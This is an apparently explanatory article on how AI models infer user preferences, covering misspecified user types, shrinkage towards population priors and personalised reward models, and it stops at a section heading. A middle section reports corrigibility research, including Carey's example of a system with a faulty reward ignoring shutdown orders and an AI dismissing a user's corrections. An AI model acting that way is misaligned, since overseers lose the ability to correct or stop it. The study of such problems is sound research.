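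An assistant that chooses its own questions by expected information gain may not discover that neither type fits. If the two types start out equally probable, asking the user to choose between a short and a detailed answer about a recipe has an expected gain of 0.28 bits. Asking for the same choice about a medicine has the same expected gain, because neither type's preference depends on the topic. The assistant therefore has no reason to ask about both.

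If the system asks ten questions about recipes, the user will typically pick eight short answers and two detailed ones, which gives odds of 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1 in favor of type A. Ten questions about medicines would typically give the same odds in favor of type B. In either case the chosen type's predictions match the answers perfectly, so comparing the two would not reveal a problem. If the system chose between the two topics at random for each question, the recorded answers would at least include the difference between topics, and a designer could find it.

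Asking directly whether the preferred length depends on the topic still has an expected gain of zero, because types A and B would both answer no. If the designers added the missing type C, whose preferred length does depend on the topic, and gave all three types equal probability, the expected gain would rise to 0.92 bits, assuming everyone answered truthfully.

An assistant also has less reason to ask questions as it grows more confident. A question's expected information gain cannot exceed the remaining entropy, which is about 0.04 bits once the odds reach 256 to 1. An assistant that stops asking when the best available question offers less than 0.05 bits would therefore stop before exploring the topic.

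The assistant's choice of questions also complicates Berk's theorem, which assumes a fixed source of data. Type A is closest to this user if the questions are about recipes, and type B if they are about medicines. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies learners whose actions affect what they observe, and points out that those actions sometimes never converge.

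### When a wrong type does no harm

A defender of short lists can reply that the assistant only needs to give the right answer, even if it describes the user incorrectly. Suppose it must use the same answer length for every question. The user picks short answers 60 per cent of the time, so short is the better choice. The assistant would also choose short if it treated the user as type A, so the error in the type makes no difference here.

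In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) make this reply precise. They study an agent that plans its actions using a list of hypothesised types for the other agents it meets. They compare it with an ideal agent that plans in the same way but always knows the true types.

In one of their examples, an agent has to match another player's move once. The player alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent has two hypotheses, that the player always goes right or that the player repeats the sequence left, right, right. Both are wrong on some moves, but both correctly predict right on the second move, so the agent succeeds by then. If its only hypothesis is instead that the player alternates starting with right, it makes the wrong move every time and always expects to succeed on the next one.

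Albrecht and colleagues call a set of types *critical* if it can trap the agent in an endless cycle like this. They prove that if the set is not critical and the agent only picks actions that the ideal agent might also have picked, both agents have the same probability of completing the task. This result assumes that the agents' only goal is to finish, regardless of how long it takes. Under a stricter condition, probabilistic bisimulation, the two agents also have the same probability of finishing by any given deadline. This condition requires a way to pair the states of the two interactions so that paired states lead to equivalent states with equal probability.

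These results support the reply because none of them requires the types to be accurate. They are harder to use as a safeguard, because checking their conditions means comparing the agent with one that knows the true types, and a designer who knew the true types would put them on the list. The theorems also concern tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't, while an assistant can serve someone fairly well, or well on one topic and badly on another.

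The reply fails for the user with the recipes and medicines once the assistant can vary its answers by topic. An assistant that always gives short answers matches the user's preferred length 80 per cent of the time for recipes and 20 per cent for medicines. Its average is 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for an assistant that knew about the difference.

The reply can also fail when the assistant must use one length throughout, if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose an answer that is too short does three times as much harm as one that is too long. Under type A, a short answer will be wrong 20 per cent of the time, for an expected harm of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and a detailed answer will be wrong 80 per cent of the time, for an expected harm of 0.8, so the assistant chooses short. At the user's true rate, the expected harm is 1.2 for short and 0.6 for detailed, so it should have chosen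 detailed. The same mistake occurs whenever an answer that is too short is between 1.5 and 4 times as harmful as one that is too long.

A type may also be right for one decision and wrong for another. If most earlier users who liked short answers also liked a casual tone, type A may include both preferences. The assistant could then get the length right and the tone wrong, and a test of length alone would not detect the error.

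### Why a confident system may disregard corrections

A user who receives a short answer about a medicine can object by choosing the detailed one. If the odds favour type A by 256 to 1, this choice lowers the probability that the user is type A only to 98.5 per cent. Type A users choose a detailed answer one time in five, so the assistant treats the objection as an ordinary lapse. Bringing the odds back to even would take four detailed choices in a row, or 40 in a row after 200 choices at the same overall rate.

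AI safety researchers have studied a more serious version of this problem, in which a person tries to stop a system or change its course. Much of the work uses *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a framework in which a person and an AI system share a goal that only the person knows, so the system must learn it from the person's actions. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a system of this kind that can act at once or first give the person a chance to switch it off. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), they found that the system will accept shutdown if it is trying to maximise the person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is.

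If the proposed action has an unknown value U, and switching off is worth zero, then

value of acting = E[U]

value of asking a person who never errs = E[max(U, 0)]

Asking is better than acting directly whenever the action might be harmful, because the person will block it if it is. If the system is sure that U is positive, asking and acting directly have the same value.

Suppose a short answer from the chat assistant is worth 1 to a type A user and −1 to a type B user, and that users wrongly approve or reject a proposal 10 per cent of the time. At even odds, sending the answer without asking is worth 0 on average and asking first is worth 0.4, so the assistant asks. At 256 to 1 in favour of type A, sending it without asking is worth 0.99 and asking first is worth 0.90, so the assistant doesn't ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the related result that, when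 the human is only boundedly rational, a robot has a reason to leave its off-switch working only if the robot is uncertain.

Berk's theorem makes this worrying because a system with the wrong list of types can become certain and still be wrong. A commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, who advised on the post, gives the example of an AI convinced that a person loves vanilla ice cream. The AI will not change its mind when the person asks for chocolate, and may instead attribute the request to a bias against admitting a plain taste. The commenter defends systems that ask only when they are unsure, "so long as the robot has calibrated uncertainty", but a wrong list of types undermines that calibration.

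### How missing features affect obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) begins by arguing that robots should sometimes disobey. A self-driving car should let its owner take over in snow, but not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In the paper's model, a human gives orders and a robot uses them to infer how much the human values different features of an action. The human knows these values and shares the robot's goal, but sometimes gives a poor order. If the robot's model is right, acting on its best estimate earns at least as much reward on average as following every order. The best robot obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes.

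The argument changes if the assistant's model cannot represent what the user wants. Suppose an assistant scores answers by multiplying their length by a weight. A positive weight favours the longest answer and a negative weight favours the shortest, so no weight makes a medium-length answer score higher than both. Milli and colleagues give an equivalent example with three actions, in which the robot never carries out an order for the middle one. However often the human repeated the order, the robot would only revise its estimate of the weight, and no value of the weight matches what the human wants.

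In simulations, robots that lacked some of the features the human cared about obeyed less often than they would have with the correct model, and some did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than with the correct model, and still learned to outperform blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features. But Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) warn in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that a more expressive model can more easily mistake a wish it cannot represent for slight noise.

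The estimation method also matters. A maximum likelihood estimate ignores the prior and picks the values that make the human's orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using this estimate follows the human's first order whenever any other robot that infers values from orders would. They also prove that the robot's actions don't change if it misjudges how error-prone the human is. A full Bayesian robot has neither guarantee.

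### Shutdown commands and their limits

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) extends the problem to errors in the system's own code. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which and can tell the system what to do. In 10 per cent of cases, a sign error makes the system calculate the risky action's value as 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human orders. The loss of 50 occurs in 5 per cent of games and contributes −2.5 to the average, more than the possible gains can offset. Adding an instruction to shut down does not help, because the faulty system calculates that ignoring it is better.

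The earlier theorems do not rule this out because they assume the system has the correct posterior. A faulty reward function violates that assumption, and Carey points out that a faulty prior could cause the same problem. Milli and colleagues had proposed that a robot obey at first while it checks whether its model fits the human's orders. But Carey describes a robot that passes this check with a perfect score even though it cannot tell a good action from a bad one, and then keeps choosing the bad action.

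This argument applies to systems that treat a correction only as evidence about what the person wants. A designer can instead make the correction binding. When Carey hard-codes the system to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can achieve an average reward of 0.9, unless the system can avoid the situations in which the instruction works. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes another method, which can modify any goal so that the system accepts updates, even if the system is not trying to maximise a human's utility.

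The evidence for this danger consists mostly of proofs and small simulated games. The controlling teacher in the CURIO experiments resembles it, but Wan and colleagues attribute the teacher's behaviour to the training reward, not to a posterior that had settled on the wrong type. A chat assistant that only chooses the length of its answers is also much easier to overrule than the systems Carey considers. Its designers could have it follow any explicit request for more detail, whatever type it has inferred. The user with the recipes and medicines would then get a detailed answer on request, but the assistant would still classify them as type A, so they would have to ask again at the next question about a medicine.

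## When does the population prior outweigh a user's own answers?

Unlike the user with the recipes and medicines, who matched no type on the assistant's list, an atypical user matches a listed type that the system has learned from other people is rare. Suppose that 95 per cent of earlier users preferred short answers and 5 per cent preferred detailed ones, and that each type still picks its favoured length 80 per cent of the time. The prior odds are then 19 to 1 in favour of "short". Each detailed choice favours "detailed" by 4 to 1, so two of them favour it by 16 to 1, which leaves "short" more probable at 54 per cent. A third detailed choice makes the ratio 64 to 1 and raises the probability of "detailed" to 77 per cent.

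An assistant that asks two questions and then serves the more probable type will therefore give everyone short answers, whatever they say, so it could skip the questions. This is still the best policy if the aim is to be right as often as possible. It suits 95 per cent of users, whereas an assistant that ignored the prior and followed the two answers, tossing a coin when they disagreed, would suit 80 per cent.

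With three questions, the prior no longer determines the result alone, but accuracy still differs sharply between the two groups. The assistant now gets the length right for 99 per cent of users who prefer short answers and 51 per cent of those who prefer detailed ones, or 97 per cent overall. Without the prior, it would be right for 90 per cent of each group. The prior therefore raises overall accuracy by 7 points but lowers it by 38 points for the rarer users who prefer detailed answers.

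More answers close this gap fairly quickly, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of a type's rarity. To identify a user from a type that makes up one in twenty users, the assistant needs to see three more detailed choices than short ones. For a type that makes up one in a thousand, it needs to see five more. But assistants often stop early. If this assistant asked five questions, as CAPE does, it would correctly identify 74 per cent of users from the one-in-twenty type, but only 33 per cent from the one-in-a-thousand type.

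### Shrinkage towards the average

The desire for detail is really a matter of degree. Let θ be the amount of detail a user wants, and suppose that θ follows a normal distribution across the population, with mean M and variance A. Each answer gives θ plus a random error with variance σ², so the average of n answers, ȳ, has an error variance of σ²/n. Bayes' rule multiplies two bell curves, one from the population and one from the answers:

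p(θ | answers) ∝ exp(−(θ − M)² / 2A) × exp(−n(ȳ − θ)² / 2σ²)

The product is another bell curve. At its peak the two pulls balance, so (θ − M)/A = n(ȳ − θ)/σ², and solving for θ gives the estimate

θ̂ = M + w(ȳ − M), where w = nA / (nA + σ²)

The estimate lies between the population average, M, and the average of the user's own n answers, with weight w on the user's average. Statisticians call the pull towards M *shrinkage*. If the population variance is 1 and the answer variance is 4, then w = n/(n + 4), so the prior has the same effect on the estimate as four extra answers, each equal to M.

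For a user whose true preference is θ, the expected squared error with M = 0 is

(1 − w)²θ² + w²σ²/n

The first term comes from the pull towards the population average and the second from noise in the answers. After four answers, w is one half and the error is θ²/4 + 1/4. Since θ² averages 1 across the population, the average error is 0.5, half the error of 1 from using only the average of the user's own answers. But the prior increases the error for anyone with θ² above 3, or more than 1.73 standard deviations from the mean. About 8 per cent of people are that far from the mean.

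| Answers | Weight on own answers | Typical estimate for a user at 3 | Average error, with prior / without | Error for a user at 3, with prior / without | Users the prior makes worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.80 / 4.00 | 5.92 / 4.00 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 2.50 / 1.00 | 8.3% |
| 36 | 90% | 2.7 | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.18 / 0.11 | 14.6% |

The last column rises as answers accumulate because the prior helps only users whose θ² is below 2 + 4/n, and this limit falls as n grows. After 36 answers, the prior makes one user in seven worse off, but by then the errors are so small that few users would notice.

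### Who bears the errors

In the prior's defense, the average error of 0.5 is the lowest any method can achieve if the prior is correct. *Sharp regret bounds for empirical Bayes and compound decision problems* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2021) uses this minimum as the benchmark for methods that must learn the prior from data.

The defence also holds for users who look unusual. The assistant sees only the average answer, ȳ, and not the true preference, θ. Among all users whose four answers average 3, the true preferences average 1.5, because moderate people with unrepresentative answers far outnumber people with extreme preferences. Fewer than 2 per cent of these users have a true preference of 3 or more, so an assistant that took their answers at face value would overestimate nearly all of their preferences.

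The objection is that the same people bear the errors each time and don't share in the majority's gain. For the user at 3, the pull towards the average contributes 2.25 of the 2.50 and always acts in the same direction. If the assistant starts afresh in each conversation, this user gets answers that are too short every time, while someone near the average gets small errors in both directions. Koenker and Gu warn in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) that procedures with good overall performance may still "fail spectacularly for some subpopulations or individuals". A later section reports how large such gaps are in trained reward models.

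Both sides have their arithmetic right, but they disagree about whether a designer should minimise an average over people. It therefore matters how much average accuracy the designer would lose by protecting the user at 3.

### Learning the prior from other people

A real system has to estimate M and A from its users, which statisticians call *empirical Bayes*. Its best-known form is the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks a set of measurements by an amount calculated from their spread. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved that, with three or more normally distributed measurements, the estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the measurements themselves, whatever the true values are.

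The guarantee covers only the total error, so shrinkage can make individual estimates worse. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Shrinkage reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of the first nine, but the error for the tenth nearly doubled, from 1.08 to 2.04. The chapter says unshrunken estimates remain popular because people want to protect individuals from "the tyranny of the majority". According to *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022), exceptional cases also reduce the method's overall benefit.

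*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) gives the standard example. It uses the batting averages of 18 baseball players over their first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01. The sample deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter who had started at .400. The shrunken estimate for him was .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season.

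### Capping the pull

In 1971, Efron and Morris had proposed a compromise, the *limited-translation estimator*. It shrinks an estimate as usual but never moves it more than a fixed distance from the individual's own average. With the distance written as D standard errors (the standard error is the typical size of the error in ȳ), the rule for someone above the population average is

θ̂ = the larger of the shrunken estimate and ȳ − D × standard error

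and the rule for someone below it is the mirror image.

After four answers, the standard error in the chat example is 1. With D = 1, the assistant halves any ȳ between −2 and 2, as before, and moves any ȳ outside that range by 1 toward 0. The expected error for the user at 3 falls from 2.50 to 1.78. A user's expected error can't exceed 2, however unusual they are, whereas under ordinary shrinkage it has no upper limit. The average error across the population rises only from 0.50 to 0.53.

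The cap raises the average error only slightly because it affects few people. Koenker and Gu obtained the same average of 0.53 when they simulated a rule with almost exactly this cap. They derived the rule from a 1952 proposal by Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann to minimise the average error subject to a ceiling on anyone's expected error. This is equivalent to assuming that a fraction ε of users come from some unknown population, chosen to be as unfavourable as possible. A cap of one standard error corresponds to an ε of about 5 per cent. When Koenker and Gu raised ε to 10, 20 and 40 per cent, the average error rose to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.69, still well below the error of 1 with no prior.

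In the baseball data, Efron and Morris used a cap of 0.68 standard errors. This lowered the highest expected error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 without shrinkage, and kept 80 per cent of shrinkage's reduction in overall error. It also changed Clemente's prediction to .351, close to the final figure of .346.

The cap made the prediction worse for another player, Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316. Ordinary shrinkage predicted .244, but the cap held the prediction down to .218, which increased what was already the largest error in the dataset. Clemente and Munson both had extreme early records, and the cap treated both as partly genuine. Efron and Morris had expected it to help Clemente because they knew how well he had hit in other years. An assistant has no such history for a new user, so it can't tell from four extreme answers whether they reflect unusual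 preferences, as Clemente's record reflected unusual ability, or mostly chance, as Munson's did.

### Priors with heavier tails

Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, argue that the problem a cap corrects comes from the usual assumptions, including the normal prior, and not from Bayes' rule. A normal distribution has light tails, so it gives extreme values almost no probability. A system that uses a normal prior must therefore treat an extreme record mostly as noise.

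A result known as Tweedie's formula shows how the tails control the pull. If ȳ has a normal error with variance 1, and f is the distribution of ȳ across the whole population, the best estimate is

θ̂ = ȳ + the slope of log f at ȳ

With a normal prior, the slope is −ȳ/(A + 1), so the pull grows in proportion to the user's distance from the average. If the prior's tails fall off exponentially, the slope levels out at a constant, which works almost like a cap on the pull. A Cauchy prior has much heavier tails, and its slope is roughly −2/ȳ, so the pull fades toward zero as the user's answers get further from the average. For a user whose answers average 10, a normal prior with variance 1 gives an estimate of 5, while a Cauchy prior of similar width gives about 9.8.

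Pericchi and Perez report that heavy-tailed priors can have lower total squared error than the James–Stein estimator on the baseball data. The 80 per cent prediction intervals from these priors include Clemente's later average, unlike those from the normal prior. This is modest evidence, since it comes from 18 players whose results statisticians have known for fifty years.

They also show that a designer can reach the same estimates by keeping the original prior and giving more weight to errors on unusual people. For the two-type assistant, counting a failure with the rare type as 1.2 times as bad as a failure with the common one has the same effect on decisions as multiplying the prior odds for the rare type by 1.2. Two detailed choices would then be enough, because 16 × 1.2 is just above 19. A designer can therefore build a judgement about fairness into the system by changing the prior,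 although the resulting probabilities would no longer describe how common each type is.

Heavy tails in the response model can also disadvantage atypical users. An extreme answer may come from an unusual person or from a careless click. When Koenker and Gu spread the true values evenly over a limited range and assumed heavy-tailed noise, the estimates shrank extreme observations more strongly, because noise could now explain them. Repeated questions help to distinguish an unusual preference, which persists, from a slip, which usually doesn't.

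### Populations with two peaks

So far the population has had a single peak, and its average described a common kind of user. In an example from Polyanskiy and Wu, the average describes no one, because five of the ten measurements lie between −2.43 and 1.52 and the other five between 8.3 and 10.61. Shrinking all ten towards their mean of 4.9 moves both groups into the empty space between them. Shrinking each group towards its own mean would work better.

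Koenker and Gu measured the loss of accuracy in a milder case. Half the population has a true value of −2 and half has a true value of 2, and each person's measurement has an error variance of 1. The best rule that shrinks everyone towards the common average of 0 has an average error of 0.80, compared with 1 for no shrinkage. A rule based on the two groups has an error of about 0.27. Suppose a user's answers average 1. The first rule multiplies this by 0.8, which moves the estimate away from the upper group and towards 0, where there are no users. Under the second rule, the user almost certainly belongs to the upper group, and the estimate is 1.93.

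The rule with two peaks amounts to a list of two user types and has the same weakness. It moves the estimate for a person who is really at 0 most of the way to −2 or 2, with an expected squared error of about 2.5. The error grows without limit for people further beyond the peaks. Allowing for 20 per cent of users to come from elsewhere lowers the worst expected error to about 1.67 and raises the average to 0.41. Koenker and Gu's modified prior does this by placing considerable probability at 0, between the two peaks, where the original prior had none.

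A system can also estimate the shape of the population instead of assuming it. In the same simulations, the average error was about 0.33 when the estimate came from 100 people and 0.28 when it came from 1,000. *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (Ignatiadis and Kankanala, 2026) studies such methods, and the section on leaving the set of users open covers them further.

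### When a language model supplies the prior

All these methods need data from other people, which a new service does not have. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) gets the prior from a language model instead, and compares this approach with a *hierarchical Bayes* model, the usual method in research on consumer choice.

In such a model, each option has measurable attributes x, such as price and travel time, and user i has a list of weights βᵢ. The score of an option is the weighted sum x·βᵢ, and the scores determine the chance of each choice as in the Bradley–Terry model, with one exponential in the denominator for every option. The weights vary between people according to

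βᵢ ~ N(μ, Σ)

The system estimates μ and Σ from the choices of earlier users. They play the same roles as M and A above, but Σ also records which preferences are correlated, for example whether people who care less about price care more about speed. The distribution they define is the prior for a new user, and each choice the user makes shrinks or stretches the estimates as before.

Language models cannot sensibly guess the weights, which have no natural units. Arcanjo and colleagues therefore ask the models for amounts of money, such as how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. An answer of 30 francs means that a minute of travel counts as much as half a franc, which fixes the ratio between the weights on time and money. These answers set the prior's mean. Its spread is the same for every weight, and the weights are uncorrelated.

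The researchers tested the method on seven sets of real choices, covering Swiss and London travel, cars in the United States and China, electric cars, beer and credit cards. The main language model was Qwen3-32B. Before seeing any of a user's choices, the method predicted them with accuracy 5 to 40 percentage points higher than a prior centred on zero. But that baseline is weak. On the London trips, where the gain was largest, the zero-centred prior was right 22 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. A hierarchical Bayes model with the same information about the user did better than the language model's prior on every dataset, although the difference on beer was not statistically significant.

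Arcanjo and colleagues estimated how many surveyed users the prior was worth by fitting hierarchical models to surveys of different sizes and looking for the size at which those models outperformed the prior. By log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, the prior was worth between about 6 and 40 users. By accuracy, it was worth about 65 users on the beer dataset and at most about 6 on each of the others. Most of this value came from the task knowledge of the model that produced the prior. Details about the individual raised initial accuracy on the Swiss, London and beer data, but lowered it by 3 points on the credit card data, where the details were age, gender and income.

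The prior's early advantage mostly disappeared as choices accumulated. On the London, electric-car and beer data, a single observed choice closed the accuracy gap with the zero-centred prior. On the Swiss, US car and credit-card data, an advantage of 2 to 4 points remained at the last step all users reached, which was between 6 and 12 choices. These are averages over 100 test users per dataset, so they could hide users for whom the prior reduced accuracy.

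The hierarchical models stayed ahead, and the researchers found out why by swapping parts of the two priors. At the start, giving the language model's prior the hierarchical model's Σ changed its accuracy by no more than 2 points. After 11 choices about credit cards, the same swap raised accuracy from 70.9 to 77.5 per cent, close to the hierarchical model's 77.9. The average preference matters most before a user has made any choices, but information about how people differ matters more later because it determines what the system can infer from each choice.

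The language model was poor at judging how much people differ. When asked for a plausible range for each quantity, it gave ranges so narrow that Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen them about 16-fold before the system learned as fast as it did with their fixed spread. Such an error could greatly reduce the weight that the shrinkage formula gives to a user's own answers. If the population's standard deviation is 1 but the system uses 1/16, A falls to 1/256 and that weight becomes n/(n + 1,024). The user at 3 would still have an estimate of only 0.1 after 36 answers.

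The effect was milder in the Swiss travel data. With the stated ranges, six choices reduced log-loss only from 0.88 to 0.84, compared with 0.85 to 0.62 with the fixed spread. Accuracy after six choices was only 2 points lower, at 70 per cent against 72, partly because the narrow prior had started 4 points ahead. The researchers also asked the model eight times and used the variation in its answers as the spread. This prior was too narrow as well, because the variation came from randomness in the model's text generation and had little to do with how much travellers differ.

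## How do latent-variable reward models infer who the user is?

The hierarchical models in the previous section describe each option by measurable attributes, such as price and travel time, so a few weights can represent a traveller's preferences. A paragraph of text has no such list. Personalised reward models for AI assistants therefore learn their own description of the user, called a *latent variable* because nobody observes it directly. The model infers it from the user's choices, and the variable's meaning depends on the people in the training data.

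### What a single reward model does with disagreement

Ordinary RLHF pools choices from many people without recording who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In its example, the developers of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often.

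Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes. Including the information, rather than leaving it out, is worth −1 to each of them and 10 to each low-income user. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it does more good than harm. But the response that includes it loses four comparisons out of five, so a reward model trained on those comparisons scores it lower than the response that leaves it out.

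Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single reward model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates a point for each rival ranked below them. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give any response any score.

Their synthetic experiment shows how much this ranking can differ from a ranking by average value. Each option is a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are worth a to everyone, while the rest are worth 2a to half the population and nothing to the other half. The option at 1 has an average value of 1, the highest. But it wins only 55 per cent of its comparisons, the same as an option worth 0.45 to everyone, so the reward model ranks the two equally.

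Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking of options by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The comparisons show which option each person preferred, but not how strongly.

### Representing the spread of preferences

Distributional Preference Learning (DPL) gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and sets

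P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. If both responses have a σ of 0.5, a response with a mean of 1 beats one with a mean of 0 in 92 per cent of comparisons. If the first response divides opinion and has a σ of 3, it wins only 63 per cent. A divisive response thus wins closer to half its comparisons against both good and bad alternatives, and the model can learn σ from this pattern. Another version of DPL assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores, which allows distributions with several peaks.

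Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they combined the two without recording which standard applied. The drop shows that DPL can detect a missing influence without identifying it.

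A developer can use the spread to avoid divisive responses. The researchers tested this with "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. DPL with a fixed set of scores did so 13.4 per cent of the time when the researchers ranked responses by the bottom of their distributions (the 1 per cent quantile) instead of the mean. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

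But DPL gives every user the same distribution. It could learn that people disagree about long answers to medical questions, yet a user who had picked the long answer ten times would get the same ranking as everyone else. The formula also treats the scores of two responses as independent, so it doesn't capture that people who like one detailed answer tend to like others. A system needs that information to learn about someone from a few choices.

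### How Variational Preference Learning works

Poddar and colleagues keep this information by recording which choices came from the same person. Their method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), trains two parts together.

The *encoder* takes a set of pairs of responses that one user has labelled. A language model first converts each prompt and response into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, and an attention layer then combines the pairs. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each component of z, a vector that represents the user. In the language experiments, z had 512 or 1,024 components, depending on the language model.

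The *decoder* is the reward model. It takes z and a new response s, and returns a score r(s, z), so the same response can score differently for different users. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts the scores into choice probabilities, with r(A, z) and r(B, z) in place of r(A) and r(B).

An exact calculation would start from a prior p(z) and average the probability of each choice over every possible z. That average has no practical solution when r is a neural network, so VPL uses *variational inference*, which replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution that a network can produce. Here the simpler distribution is the encoder's output, q(z | user's pairs). Training then maximises the *evidence lower bound*:

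average over z from q of log P(user's choice | z) − β × KL(q ‖ p)

The first term measures how well the decoder predicts the user's choices, given values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution. It improves only if z contains useful information about the user and the decoder uses it.

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, introduced earlier, from the encoder's distribution to the prior. If β is 1, the whole expression can't exceed the log probability of the choice, which is why it is called a "lower bound". Developers often set β below 1 to weaken the second term.

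The prior is usually a *standard normal* distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every component. The divergence is then

KL(q ‖ p) = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

with the sum taken over the components of z. If the encoder returns a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the penalty is zero, and z carries no information about the user. For a component with a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 0.82 at a mean of 1 and 4.82 at a mean of 3. The pull towards the centre therefore grows with distance, as in the shrinkage formula for a normal prior.

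The penalty discourages the encoder from giving every training user an arbitrary code that would be useless for anyone new. Poddar and colleagues also use the prior to train an assistant that serves many users. They draw values of z from the prior and train the assistant to earn a high reward for each one. The assistant therefore gets little practice at serving users whose z is far from the values usually drawn.

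Paired choices do not fix the scale of the scores, so when one assistant is trained for many values of z, the rewards for one kind of user can be much larger than those for another and dominate the training. To prevent this, the researchers replace r(s, z) with the average probability that this user would prefer s to other responses, which always lies between 0 and 1. This average is a Borda count for a single user, so it does not mix the preferences of different people.

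### Choosing which pairs to show

Because the encoder returns a distribution over z, VPL can also choose informative questions. Poddar and colleagues draw many candidate sets of pairs and select the set whose labels would provide the most information about z. A set of Q pairs has 2^Q possible combinations of labels, and the encoder produces a posterior for each. On simulated robot tasks, the selected sets performed as well as random sets with twice as many questions.

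VPL selects its questions once, after training, and gives the same ones to every new user, unlike CAPE, which chooses questions adaptively. VPL's calculation also treats all combinations of labels as equally likely, which the expected information gain defined earlier does not.

### The tests with constructed users

Poddar and colleagues found no large dataset that realistically recorded the preferences of diverse users, so they built two. One, *Pets*, contains GPT-4's descriptions of birds, dogs, cats and rabbits. Its two user types both like birds most and rabbits least, and differ only in whether they prefer cats or dogs. The encoder receives one to four labelled comparisons between cats and dogs, so a single comparison is enough to identify the user's type.

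*UltraFeedback-P* is a harder dataset built from UltraFeedback, which scores each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each simulated user cares about only one of these scores. The two-type version uses helpfulness and honesty, and keeps only the response pairs on which the two types disagree. The four-type version uses all four scores and removes the pairs on which all four types agree.

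The table gives the percentage of test pairs for which each reward model predicted the user's choice.

| Dataset and language model | Single reward | DPL (distribution of scores) | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, cat–dog pairs only, GPT-2 | 63.27 | 70.62 | 100 |
| Pets, all pairs, GPT-2 | 94.92 | 95.00 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types, GPT-2 | 49.84 | 49.57 | 74.75 |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types, Llama 2 7B | 47.17 | 49.51 | 76.41 |
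| UltraFeedback-P, four types, GPT-2 | 53.48 | 52.92 | 61.49 |

The two-type version makes the single reward look especially weak. If two equally common types disagree on every pair, a model that ignores the user is right for exactly one of them on each pair, so its accuracy can't exceed 50 per cent. The gain from VPL falls from about 25 points with two types to 8 points with four. With four types, two or more types would answer some of the labelled pairs the same way, so those pairs reveal less about the user.

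VPL still beat the other methods when the researchers reversed a quarter of the user's labels at test time to mimic careless answers. When they reversed half, the labels carried no information, and VPL did about as well as the single reward model.

Two features of these experiments limit what they show about new people. The pairs used to identify the user come from a fixed pool of 100 for GPT-2 or 16 for Llama 2, which the researchers compare to asking users to answer part of a known survey. They call this a limitation because learning from ordinary conversation would be more useful. The test users also belong to the same two or four types as the training users, so the experiments don't test anyone of a new type.

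On UltraFeedback-P, Poddar and colleagues set β to zero, which removed the pull towards the prior. The accuracies of 74.75 and 61.49 per cent are therefore evidence for learning a user vector but not for the full variational method.

### When the model ignores the user

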